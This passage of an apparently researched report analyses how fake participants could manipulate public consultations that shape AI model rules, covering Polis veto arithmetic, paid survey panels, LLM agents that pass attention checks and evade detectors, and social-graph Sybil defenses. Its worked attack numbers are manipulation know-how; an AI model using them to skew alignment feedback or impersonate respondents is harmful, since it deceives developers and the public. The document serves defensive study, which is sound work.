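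Neither account describes a Sybil test, in which organizers add known fake participants and check whether they are caught. Both accounts list limitations, including small samples and subjective decisions by the researchers, but neither lists fake participants as one. Both teams published their data, so outsiders can look for accounts that vote suspiciously alike. However, the random IDs in the US data cannot show whether two such accounts belong to the same person.

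Conitzer and colleagues discuss alternatives to drawing a representative sample of people to give feedback. A developer could let the people affected by a model elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Either method might give people more influence than a survey does, but both require a list of who may vote or delegate. An operator with many accounts on that list could elect a representative or collect delegated votes.

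In their more recent statements, the companies describe seeking feedback rather than letting an open vote decide. Anthropic asked experts for feedback on its 2026 constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment, its name for the 2025 project. OpenAI has said it hopes to include more people, but also that one of the two methods it tried, having a researcher read the responses and propose changes, will not work well with larger numbers. A bigger consultation would therefore probably give fake participants more ways to enter, and humans would read less of what they submit.

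### How Polis scores a statement

Polis, the voting platform in the US experiment, adds up votes and also places participants on a map, with people who vote alike close together. It then divides the map into opinion groups. Huang and colleagues' participants fell into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the nonprofit that maintains Polis, sets out how the groups enter the score. If *V*<sub>g</sub> members of group *g* voted on a statement and *A*<sub>g</sub> of them agreed, then

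$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

Each fraction estimates how likely a random member of that group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. The score is the product of these estimates over all groups, so a statement needs support in every group to score high.

If the estimates for two real groups are 80% and 70%, the score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Suppose an attacker then adds 48 accounts that all vote "disagree", and Polis treats them as a third group. That group's estimate is 1/50, or 2%, so the score falls to about 0.01. Even a group of five such accounts would have an estimate of 1/7 and reduce the score to 0.08.

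Adding more honest participants would not help as long as the groups stayed the same. If 100,000 people joined the two real groups and voted in the same proportions, the score would still be about 0.01. In an ordinary vote, by contrast, an attacker needs more fake voters as the number of real voters grows.

The Computational Democracy Project says the veto is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", so even one small group united against a statement can stop it from scoring highly. A speaker in a transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, recalls a Polis designer explaining that a group of five would remain visible on the screen beside one of tens of thousands. The rule protects five Sybils as well as five real people with an unpopular opinion.

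A fake group can't directly raise a statement's score, because the score is multiplied by the group's estimate, which is never above 1. But it can help one statement by lowering the scores of others. For example, if one statement scores 0.77 and another 0.56, and the 48 fake accounts reject the first and support the second, the scores become about 0.02 and 0.55, so the second statement now ranks higher.

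Whether this matters depends on how the cutoff is set. Huang and colleagues used a fixed quota of 95 ideas, chosen to match Anthropic's existing constitution, so every idea that dropped out made room for another. The lowest score included was 0.723. If the researchers had instead set 0.723 as the cutoff in advance, the statement at 0.55 would have been excluded no matter how many others the attacker pushed below the cutoff, and the constitution would have been shorter.

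An attacker may have trouble getting fake accounts to form a separate group, because the software groups accounts only if they vote alike on many statements and differently from everyone else. To block dozens of statements, the accounts would also have to reject ideas that nearly everyone likes, which would look odd. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that many ways of manipulating the platform would be trivial to detect in the data, and that most organizations need not worry about manipulation.

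That may be true of a town council with a few hundred voters, but a leading company's AI model is a much more valuable target. Noticing a strange group is also easier than showing that it is fake. The Computational Democracy Project warns that a large turnout from one extreme camp is not manipulation, and considers it valuable. An organizer who deleted every group that rejected popular statements would defeat the purpose of the scoring rule.

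### Joining a group instead of forming one

Fake participants could also vote like an existing group on most statements and differ only on the statement they are targeting. Suppose estimated agreement with a statement is 90% in group A, and 43 of the 50 voters in group B agree with it. The statement scores 0.76, which is enough to enter the constitution. Three fake members of group B who vote "disagree" would lower the score to 0.72, just below the cutoff.

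Promoting a statement is harder than blocking one. If 38 of B's 50 voters agree, the statement scores about 0.68 and needs 15 fake agreements in B to pass the threshold. When most of a group already agrees, one more agreement changes the proportion less than one more disagreement does. Supermajority rules favor blocking for a similar reason.

These small numbers are plausible for the US experiment, where many statements were close to the cutoff and the median score was 0.70. Participants voted on an average of 34 statements each, out of an eventual 275, so each statement received at most about 139 votes on average.

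Fake personas don't lose interest as people do, so each could vote on all 275 statements. Fifty such accounts would make up about 5% of the participants but cast more than a quarter of the votes on an average statement. Limiting the number of votes per account would remove this advantage, but it would also discard some votes from the most committed real participants. Organizers could instead give every account the same total weight.

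On Remesh, another platform for large group discussions, organizers usually define the opinion groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. A statement's score is the lowest approval rate in any group. An attacker cannot then add a new group. But if participants report their own group without verification, fake participants can join the smallest group, where each vote changes the approval rate most, and that group's rate alone can decide the score.

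### What a final review can stop

These votes are advisory, and each developer's staff decide what to adopt. This is a strong defense against plainly bad rules. For example, staff would almost certainly reject a proposed rule that a chatbot should recommend one company's vapes.

In its review, OpenAI checked for errors and also weighed participants' preferences against its safety policy and against risks that their rankings could not reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. It was also less willing to change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. The British case also supports this defense, since the department discarded the bots' answers and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

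Many decisions about a model are choices between defensible rules. When Huang and colleagues asked their two models whether the moon landing was faked, the one trained on the public's principles explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the one trained on Anthropic's existing principles declined to answer. A company might choose either policy for disputed subjects and could want to know which one people prefer. If fake participants had tilted the consultation towards refusal, a reviewer looking for harmful rules would have found nothing wrong.

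In OpenAI's consultation, participants disagreed with the Model Spec mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Real people disagree about all of these, and a government, an industry or a political movement might want to influence what a chatbot says about them.

The checks before OpenAI's review would not have exposed a fake crowd. In one of the company's two methods, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought it closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes, and an AI model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. Both methods tested the proposals on answers from the same participants who had prompted them, so fake rankings could have led to a proposal and then counted as evidence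 for it. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to participants, and says its interpretation may not match what they intended. Asking a new, separately recruited group about each proposal would test the interpretation and make a single fake crowd less useful.

Reviewers also tend to pay more attention to what a consultation proposes than to what it leaves out. A rule blocked by fake votes is harder to spot than a planted one because it looks like the many honest suggestions that failed to win enough support. To find blocked rules, reviewers could read the statements that scored well in every group but one, then check the accounts in that group.

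Even if a review makes no mistakes, other companies and regulators may still cite the consultation's results, such as participants' 80% agreement with the Model Spec, as evidence of public opinion without knowing who the participants were. The inflated count on regulations.gov misled journalists even though it changed no comments, and Techdirt argues that the fake net neutrality comments helped the regulator justify a decision that most Americans opposed.

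Giving the organizer the final word also means that outsiders have to trust its decisions about who was fake. The British department removed three-quarters of the responses, which reversed the result in favor of its own proposal. The evidence it described makes this look justified. But it refused Maani and Gilmore's first two requests for data, and when it eventually released the content of the responses, it withheld the technical records that would have let them check its judgment. People would reasonably suspect an AI company that discarded most of the answers it received and announced that the rest supported its policy, even if the company was right. It could let an independent auditor see its technical records without publishing participants' personal data.

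Communities that write rules for their own models may have no separate reviewer. The Collective Intelligence Project's community-model tool also requires support in every opinion group, so a small group can block a rule there too. If 11 of a group's 12 voters support a rule, the group's estimated support under the Polis formula is 86%. Three fake members voting against it bring that down to 71%. In the Second Life Project, a few such votes might have kept out the rule about legal counsel, and the result would have looked like ordinary disagreement. Members of a community this small may know one another, so they could check the list of voters against the people they have met.

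## Does recruiting a paid panel keep fake participants out?

A survey panel is a pool of people who sign up to answer questionnaires for money. A developer who recruits from one, as the researchers did in the US experiment behind Anthropic's public constitution, is protected from fake participants only as well as the panel company checks its members.

### What a panel checks

CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research* lists the checks on Connect, the company's own panel. New members show a government ID, and the company then tracks their devices and behavior across surveys. It permanently bans anyone it catches using AI. Prolific, another large panel, also verifies IDs, according to *The AI agent debate in online research* by its chief executive, Bradley (2026). But the commentary *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says most research platforms ask for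 very little proof that a participant is human.

Only some of these checks tie one person to one account. An ID check does so if the company also looks for the same document or face on its other accounts. Payment details are weaker evidence because one person can hold several bank accounts. A device check can catch someone who runs ten accounts from one laptop, but not someone with ten cheap phones, and it may flag a couple who share a computer. Comparing a member's answers with earlier ones can reveal that an account has changed hands, but not how many accounts one person has.

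People can also transfer accounts after the company has verified them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker IDs for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

### An automated respondent that passes attention checks

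Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that can take surveys on its own. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes its two parts. One reads the survey page and enters answers at a human pace. The other is a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, that plays a persona with a given age, education, income, home state and party, and keeps its new answers consistent with its earlier ones.

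Westwood tested the model on 20 attention checks, which are questions that catch people who aren't reading, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. The model answered each one as 300 different personas and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also nearly always declined to write computer code or recite the Constitution, tasks it could do but few survey takers could.

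One added sentence of instruction was enough to bias the answers. When Westwood told the personas to favor the Republicans, their support for the Republican candidate in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, but they still reported their assigned parties. A pollster who checked only the sample's mix of parties would have seen nothing unusual.

Later tests mostly show that attention checks no longer separate people from AI. For *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small, freely available models through their own survey 600 times, and the models passed the attention checks whenever they finished the survey. In CloudResearch's test, 92% of AI respondents passed all four checks, compared with 88% of humans. Prolific's agents did worse, passing 68% of the time compared with 86% for humans, but the checks would still have let most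 of the agents through.

However, Westwood generated most of the answers directly from the language model, without filling in a live survey. The 99.8% therefore measures how good the answers were, not whether the program could join a panel and stay there. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main objection. On a well-run panel, a fake respondent also needs a credible account history and has to avoid looking like the operator's other accounts. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound, and Westwood also says that an attacker would need accounts and that the panel would have to select them.

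### How few fakes reverse a result

Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. These numbers are small because the polls were close. Fake responses filled in by hand would have had the same effect.

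Suppose a developer asks 1,000 panel members whether its chatbot should challenge conspiracy theories unprompted, and 520 say yes and 480 say no. An attacker wants "no" to win.

| How the fakes get in | Fakes needed | Result (yes to no) |
|---|---:|---:|
| They join the 1,000 real people | 41 | 520 to 521 |
| They replace a random mix of real people | about 40 | 499 to 501 |
| They replace only people who would have said yes | 21 | 499 to 501 |

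Panels usually sell a fixed number of places, so fakes tend to replace real people. Quotas could help an attacker choose whom to replace. If young women in cities mostly favor "yes", fakes posing as them will mostly take places from "yes" voters.

The attacker may need far more than 40 accounts to get 40 places. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that Prolific had about 102,000 active members in the United States. If the panel filled the 1,000 places at random from that pool, the attacker would need about 4,200 accounts to expect 40 places. In Canada, with about 12,800 active members, the attacker would need about 530. But if the places went to whoever responded first, 40 fast accounts might be enough. A developer can make an attack much harder by asking the panel to invite members at random.

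### Real people who paste in AI answers

A panel member can copy the questions into a chatbot and submit its answers, which gives the developer a language model's opinions instead of the human ones it paid for. An identity check would not catch this, because the panel member is a real person with one account.

Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 survey submissions. Members had used ChatGPT to help with 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the members accounted for 64% of those. The share of submissions made with help from any AI could be higher, because most of these members also used other AI services.

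Surveys that ask for written answers may tempt more people to use AI. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) compared what 928 Prolific participants typed with what they submitted, and concluded that about 9% had got their answers from AI or some other outside source. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found signs of AI use in under 10% of Prolific participants but over 80% of those on MTurk. They found no sign of it among 50 Prolific participants whom they had politely asked not to use AI.

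Panels do little to punish participants who use AI. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI. Prolific's detector for pasted answers covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed formats, which preference data often uses. Since a few people do most of the pasting, a panel could remove much of it by tracking members across studies.

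### One person with several accounts

One person can run five Sybil accounts by hand, and a test for AI would pass all five. Litman found a worldwide industry of people who fill in surveys for money, and concluded that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little English. Asher and colleagues found that flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. This could mean that one person was running several accounts, but housemates can share a location too.

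The panel company should look for duplicates, because it can compare accounts by identity document, payment details, device and location. Westwood suggests that researchers ask panel companies how often they recheck members' identities and how many surveys a member may take per day, and treat a panel as high-risk if the company won't answer.

### Fully automated respondents

An attacker who automates many accounts gets the cheap crowd of fake respondents that Westwood warns about. So far this seems rare on the better panels. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues surveyed 5,200 respondents on ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected automation in 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of these automated respondents behaved like old-fashioned scripts rather than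 language models.

Prolific paid for that study, which used the company's own detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not test the detector.

University researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real people failed, then used the five tests that worked best on seven platforms. At least one test was failed by 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk. Some of these were probably people pasting in answers, so the figures likely overstate the share of automated respondents.

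| Who ran the test | Real people | AI respondents caught | Real people wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CloudResearch, on its own detector | 500+ | all of 500+ | under 1% |
| Prolific, on its own detector | 125 | all of 125 | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | 211 | all that ran unaided, except one custom agent | 2.4% |

A perfect score in a small test doesn't rule out errors, since a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of people would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of 125. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, also explains that Prolific chose members with the highest approval ratings as its real people, and they may be easier to recognize than newcomers. In the same test, a set of visual illusions caught every AI respondent but also flagged 29% of the humans.

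Even a good detector may flag more real participants than fakes. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are automated, a test that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2.4% of real participants will also remove about 24 real people. This would hardly affect the result if the errors fell evenly across the sample, but would matter more if they fell mainly on one group, such as people who dictate their answers.

The custom agent that evaded Zhang and colleagues' tests is the most worrying case. Its designer knew the tests and could practice on them. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes, versus about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money, but an attacker who wants to change a model's behavior doesn't need a profit. Running it 41 times, enough to reverse the vote in the example above, would cost about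 $255, plus the price of the accounts.

Keeping the tests secret seems to protect a panel better than the cost of running agents does. Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build six agents without seeing the tests, and caught all six. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, three of which ran on an ordinary high-end computer with no usage fees. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The agents were easier to detect from their written answers than from their timing or ratings, so developers have a reason to include an open question even when they only need votes.

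### Drawing participants by lot

Organizers can also stop people from signing themselves up by drawing names or addresses at random from a list of the whole population and inviting only those people. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) points out that bad actors then have no way to put themselves in the sample. Westwood thinks polls drawn from addresses are probably immune to this kind of attack.

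Suppose a country has 10 million addresses, and the organizers write to 10,000 of them and expect 1,000 replies. An attacker who wanted 40 places on the panel would need to control about 40,000 addresses. Creating more online accounts would not help. The attacker could still try to buy invitations from recipients, and an invited person could paste in a chatbot's answers.

This protection takes money and time. If each letter cost $3 and one person in ten replied, the organizers would spend $30 per participant on postage, before any reminders or payments. Bradley puts the price of a good respondent from a panel like Prolific at $8.26, though that is the company's own figure. A lottery also needs a reliable list of people to draw from. Many countries have one, but there is no list of everyone who uses a chatbot sold around the world.

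The greater loss may be openness, because people who care strongly about a rule can't take part unless they happen to be selected for the panel. A developer could reduce this loss by letting anyone propose statements but counting only the votes of people chosen by lot.

Checking volunteers against an official list afterwards does not work as well. Pew Research Center tried this with 11,114 people from an ordinary online sample, keeping only those it could match to a national voter file. It found that this slightly increased error, because most of the people it removed were genuine respondents, including some who had declined to give their name or address. Figures from Verasight, a panel company that matches its members to the voter file, help explain this. Asked whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 95% of matched members gave the sensible answer, "no", as did 89% of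 the others.

### Meeting participants in person or on video

If all participants attend in person at the same time, an operator with 40 accounts has to find 40 people, because each person can fill only one seat. This meets Douceur's condition that a system must test all identities simultaneously. If the sessions take place on different days, one person could attend several under different names unless staff check documents or faces.

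Video calls are cheaper than meeting in person and reach people who can't travel, but they give weaker evidence that a participant is real. Software can alter a face and voice. In an opinion article, *Bots, deepfakes and fake identities are sabotaging user research*, Neuss (2026) lists such deepfakes among the threats to companies that interview their users. Staff also have to watch each call, so the cost rises with every participant.

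Requiring attendance also keeps some real people away, such as those who care for someone at home or would not discuss a sensitive subject on camera. Gordon told Retraction Watch that returning to only in-person interviews would be "extremely regressive", because they usually reach a less diverse group. Prolific sells the online alternative, but the concern is fair for a developer that wants to hear from many countries. It matters less to a small community that is writing rules for its own model and may already meet in person.

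## What do social-graph Sybil defenses guarantee?

Social-graph defenses let anyone open an account, unlike lotteries and in-person meetings, which keep Sybils out by restricting who can take part. The defenses then use the relationships between accounts to decide which ones to accept. Researchers have proved limits on how many Sybils some of these defenses let through, but the proofs depend on assumptions about how real people form relationships, and the limits can be too loose to protect a close vote.

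### Why attackers need attack edges

The central idea comes from *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), a method for peer-to-peer networks that first appeared in 2006. It relies on the fact that each attack edge requires a real person's consent. An edge in the graph represents a close relationship, such as one between colleagues or relatives. The two people confirm it by agreeing on a secret key outside the system, for example by phone.

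Suppose the operator of "Finn" persuades Ema to agree on a key. The operator can share that key with a thousand other Sybils, but Ema's software treats every message that uses it as coming over the same edge. The number of attack edges therefore depends on how many relationships the attacker has formed with real people, not on how many accounts the attacker runs. *AgentValve* (2026) applies similar reasoning to payments between AI agents, noting that adding identities behind a cut in a trust network cannot increase what flows across it.

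A chatbot company does not start with a social graph, because people who rate answers don't list their friends. Yu (2011), in the tutorial *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, explains that users would have to supply this information. Yu also warns that ordinary online friendships involve too little trust, since people accept friend requests from strangers, and suggests keeping only the links between people who chat regularly or make video calls.

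If an operator creates many Sybils but gains few attack edges, a narrow cut separates a large group of accounts from everyone else. Conductance measures how narrow it is. For a group of accounts *S*,

$$\text{conductance}(S) = \frac{\text{edges leaving } S}{\text{sum of the edge counts of all accounts in } S}$$

"Finn", "Gita" and "Hugo" are linked to one another and share one attack edge, so they have three, two and two edges. These counts add up to seven, and one edge leaves the group, so the group's conductance is 1/7, or about 0.14. If the operator had 100 Sybils behind the same attack edge, each linked to ten others, the group's conductance would be 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The conductance of a whole graph is the lowest conductance of any group whose members' edge counts add up to at most half the total for all members of the graph.

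Other features of a social network are easier to fake than conductance. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, show that an attacker can reproduce the honest region's pattern of friend counts without any attack edges, and can keep the distances between accounts plausible with just one. To test conductance, they copied a Facebook network of 63,392 people and used the copy as the Sybil region. With 8,119 attack edges, the combined graph had an estimated conductance of 0.005, compared with 0.020 for the original, which was a clear sign of the attack. With 81,434 attack edges, the estimate was 0.020 again, so an attacker who makes enough friends can fake conductance too.

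A narrow cut also doesn't show which side is honest, because an attacker could build a Sybil region that looks just like the honest one. The software needs to start from a trusted seed, an account known to be honest. In SybilGuard, each user's own account is the seed. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a related proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula can resist Sybils if it treats all accounts symmetrically, although some asymmetric formulas can.

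### The acceptance test

Finding the narrowest cut directly would require a map of the whole network, and the calculation is intractable for large graphs. SybilGuard and its successors instead compare small random samples of the graph. Alvisi and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified test.

Suppose Ana wants to know whether Ben's account is in the same region as hers, and this region has *m* edges. The software draws about √*m* edges at random for Ana and the same number for Ben. It accepts Ben if the two samples share an edge. Each edge in Ben's sample has a chance of √*m*/*m*, or 1/√*m*, of also being in Ana's, so

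$$P(\text{shared edge}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)^{\sqrt{m}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

This is a version of the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. Small samples overlap because there are many pairs to compare. In a network of 10,000 people with 20 friends each, there are 100,000 edges, and two random samples of 316 edges each would share at least one edge 63% of the time. Doubling both samples to 632 edges would raise this to about 98%.

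If Ana's sample came only from the honest region and a Sybil's only from the Sybil region, the two samples could never overlap. The boundary's location is unknown, so the software draws the samples with random walks. A random walk starts at an account, follows one of its edges at random, and repeats this from each account it reaches. The last edge it crosses goes into the sample. After enough steps, the walk is about equally likely to end on any edge, wherever it began. Walks end more often at people with many friends, which is a reason to sample edges instead of accounts.

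The number of steps needed is the graph's mixing time, which is on the order of log *n* in a fast-mixing graph of *n* accounts. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) used ten-step walks on networks of more than 900,000 people from the websites Friendster and LiveJournal.

Short walks rarely cross into the Sybil region if there are few attack edges. To see why, suppose each of *n* honest accounts starts one walk of *t* steps. At any given step, on average, at most one of these walks crosses a particular attack edge into the Sybil region. With *g* attack edges, there are at most *gt* crossings in total, so the chance that a walk from a random honest account escapes is at most

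$$P(\text{escape}) \le \frac{gt}{n}$$

With 10,000 honest accounts, 100 attack edges and ten steps, the chance averages 10%. It is higher for people who have befriended Sybils or are close in the social graph to someone who has.

According to Mohaisen and Kim, fast mixing ensures that honest people's samples overlap, so the software accepts them. Scarce attack edges keep Sybils' samples from overlapping with honest ones, so the software rejects the Sybils. A network could meet one condition without the other, and the software would then either reject real people or accept Sybils.

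### How many Sybils one attack edge lets in

Sybils don't have to follow the rules of a random walk. Without further precautions, an operator could keep sending fake walks through Ema's edge until enough of them matched an edge in Ana's sample.

SybilGuard prevents this by fixing the paths in advance. Each account has a random table that pairs every incoming edge with a different outgoing edge. Two routes that cross the same edge in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. All the fake routes that enter through Ema's edge follow one path and differ only in how many steps they have left. SybilGuard registers one account for each possible number of remaining steps, so an attack edge can admit no more Sybils than there are steps in a route.

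SybilGuard accepts an account if its routes cross the verifier's, which requires long routes, on the order of √*n*·log *n* steps in a network of *n* people. When a network grows from 10,000 people to a million, √*n*·log *n* increases fifteenfold, while log *n* increases by only half. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, the required length was 197 steps for 10,000 people and 1,906 for a million. Each attack edge can admit roughly as many Sybils as a route has steps, so about 500 attack edges in the larger network could admit almost as many Sybils as there were real people. With 15,000 attack edges, most routes entered the Sybil region, and SybilGuard could no longer limit the number of Sybils.

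SybilLimit, by many of the same researchers, replaces the long routes with about √*m* short ones for each account and compares only their last edges. In each round of routes, an attacker can use one attack edge to register Sybils at up to *t* last edges in the honest region, one for each number of steps remaining. Over √*m* rounds, that makes *t*√*m* registrations. Each of the √*m* edges in Ana's sample matches an average of *t*√*m*/*m* of them, so the expected number of matches is

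$$\sqrt{m} \times \frac{t\sqrt{m}}{m} = t$$

An attack edge can therefore admit on the order of *t* Sybils, or log *n* in a fast-mixing network.

Some of Ana's routes will still end in the Sybil region, where the attacker can invent as many matches as they like. SybilLimit therefore limits how many accounts each edge in her sample can admit. Together, the edges have a total capacity of about *n* accounts, where *n* is the number of honest accounts. If a share *gt*/*n* of the edges lies in the Sybil region, those edges can admit about *gt* accounts, which is again *t* per attack edge.

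In simulations on the Friendster and LiveJournal networks, Yu and colleagues found that SybilLimit admitted about 10 Sybils per attack edge against an attacker using the best available strategy. It admitted about 20 on a smaller, slower-mixing network of 106,002 researchers linked by joint papers. An attacker would need around 100,000 attack edges to match a million honest accounts in number, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

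Any method that relies only on mixing time must admit at least a constant number of Sybils per attack edge. Yu and colleagues proved that an attacker can attach a small group of Sybils to every attack edge without making the network mix noticeably more slowly. "Finn", "Gita" and "Hugo" are such a group, and they look just like three real friends, only one of whom knows anyone else in the community. The number of Sybils that SybilLimit admits per attack edge is within a factor of log *n* of the minimum.

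Gatekeeper improves on SybilLimit when there are few attack edges. It uses random walks to choose several starting accounts and gives each about *n* tickets. An account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its neighbors one step farther out. Gatekeeper accepts an account if tickets from enough of the starting accounts reach it. Few tickets can cross a small number of attack edges, so Gatekeeper admits only on the order of log *g* Sybils per attack edge, compared with log *n* for SybilLimit. With ten attack edges in a network of a million people, log *g* is a sixth of log *n*.

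This tighter limit requires the honest region to be balanced as well as fast mixing. Balanced means that if you searched outward from each honest account until you had covered half the region, nearly every honest account would appear in a similar share of the searches. Yu knew of no theoretical evidence that social networks have this property, but reported that Gatekeeper let in fewer Sybils than SybilLimit in tests with 60 attack edges on networks of about 500,000 accounts. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, later found that Gatekeeper did worse than SybilLimit in their simulations, and thought this was probably because the networks were not balanced enough. SybilLimit may therefore be the safer choice for a developer that knows little about its users' network.

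### Ranking accounts by trust

Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for companies that can see the whole social graph and have staff to inspect suspicious accounts. It ranks each account by the probability that a short random walk from a trusted seed account ends there. It calculates these probabilities without simulating individual walks.

The company divides a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them. If *T*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) is the trust that account *v* holds after round *i*, then

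$$T_i(v) = \sum_{u \text{ linked to } v} \frac{T_{i-1}(u)}{\text{number of } u\text{'s friends}}$$

SybilRank stops after about log *n* rounds, when trust has spread through the honest region but little has crossed the attack edges. It then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends, so that accounts don't rank high merely because they have many links.

Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five honest accounts, four Sybils and one attack edge. They give 324 units of trust to each of two seeds. After four rounds, the honest accounts hold 550 of the 648 units. Each honest account has at least 30 units per friend, while no Sybil has more than 18. If the process continues for more than 50 rounds, every account, honest or Sybil, ends up with 27 units per friend.

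If the honest region mixes fast and the attack edges fall at random, the number of Sybils that rank above honest accounts is on the order of *g* log *n*. An attacker would do better by befriending people close to the seeds, but in simulations this made SybilRank only moderately less effective.

SybilRank ranks accounts without labeling any as real or fake, because Cao and colleagues expected every cutoff to leave fakes above it and real people below. They propose that staff check a sample from each part of the ranking to estimate its share of fakes, then concentrate on the parts with the highest shares. In one simulation, they attached 5,000 Sybils to a 10,000-person sample of Facebook through 1,500 attack edges. A random honest account then ranked above a random Sybil 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranking this weak can help staff decide where to look first, but an organizer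 who used it to exclude accounts automatically would lose many real people.

All the guarantees in the table assume that the honest region is fast mixing.

| Method | Sybils per attack edge | Condition on attack edges | Honest accounts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | order of √*n*·log *n* | well below √*n*/log *n* | nearly all; 99.8% in a simulation with a million people |
| SybilLimit | order of log *n* | well below *n*/log *n* | nearly all; about 95% in tests on real networks |
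| Gatekeeper | order of log *g* | at most about *n*/log *n*, in a balanced network | most |
| SybilRank | order of log *n* rank above honest accounts | placed at random | depends on the cutoff |

### Real people who fail the test

SybilLimit guarantees that, with high probability, nearly every honest account will accept nearly every other honest account, but nobody can predict which accounts will be the exceptions. If it accepted 95% of honest accounts in a consultation with 10,000 real participants, 500 people would lose their votes.

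Yu considers even a 20% rate of wrongful rejection acceptable for most applications. A backup network, for example, could still store files on the other 80% of honest machines. In a public vote, however, each rejected person loses their say. The rejected people may also come mainly from one group. Cao and colleagues warn that too little trust may reach honest people who have few connections to the seeds, and recommend placing seeds in every major community. A developer that chose only English-speaking programmers as seeds might exclude many farmers in Kenya without noticing.

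SybilLimit also requires each newcomer to form at least five links. People with fewer can borrow a friend's list of accepted accounts, but others won't accept theirs, so their votes won't count. Yu calls this requirement minor, but it may be harder to meet for a recent immigrant who wants to comment on how a chatbot treats immigrants than for someone joining a file-sharing network with colleagues.

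A vote also needs a single list of voters, which a peer-to-peer network can do without. In SybilGuard and SybilLimit, each account judges the others for itself, and two honest accounts may reach different conclusions. In a simulated network of 100 people under attack, SybilGuard accepted honest accounts 87.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues point out that someone rejected by one account could still deal with most of the others, so this did not exclude 12.3% of people from the network. But if the organizer of a vote judged everyone from one trusted seed, anyone whom that seed rejected would be unable to vote.

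Relying on one seed also gives the attacker a target. No method can protect an honest account surrounded by Sybils, since most of its walks will end among them. This does little harm when each account makes its own decisions, because an attacker can't surround everybody. Yu warns that such an attack would succeed if everyone adopted the judgments of a few trusted accounts. An AI developer would have to do roughly that, so it should use many seeds in different communities and avoid revealing which accounts they are.

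### What share of the voters could be Sybils?

If a defense accepts all *n* honest accounts and *w* Sybils for each of *g* attack edges, the Sybils' share of the accepted accounts is

$$\text{Sybil share} = \frac{gw}{n + gw}$$

This example assumes 10,000 honest accounts and a *w* of 10, about what SybilLimit achieved on Friendster. With 100 attack edges, the defense would admit 1,000 Sybils, or 9% of the total. With 1,000 attack edges, it would admit 10,000, or 50%. The second figure is optimistic, because with one attack edge for every ten honest accounts and walks of ten steps, the upper bound on the chance that a walk escapes reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

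Under SybilGuard, with 197 Sybils per attack edge, about 51 attack edges could bring the Sybils' share to 50%.

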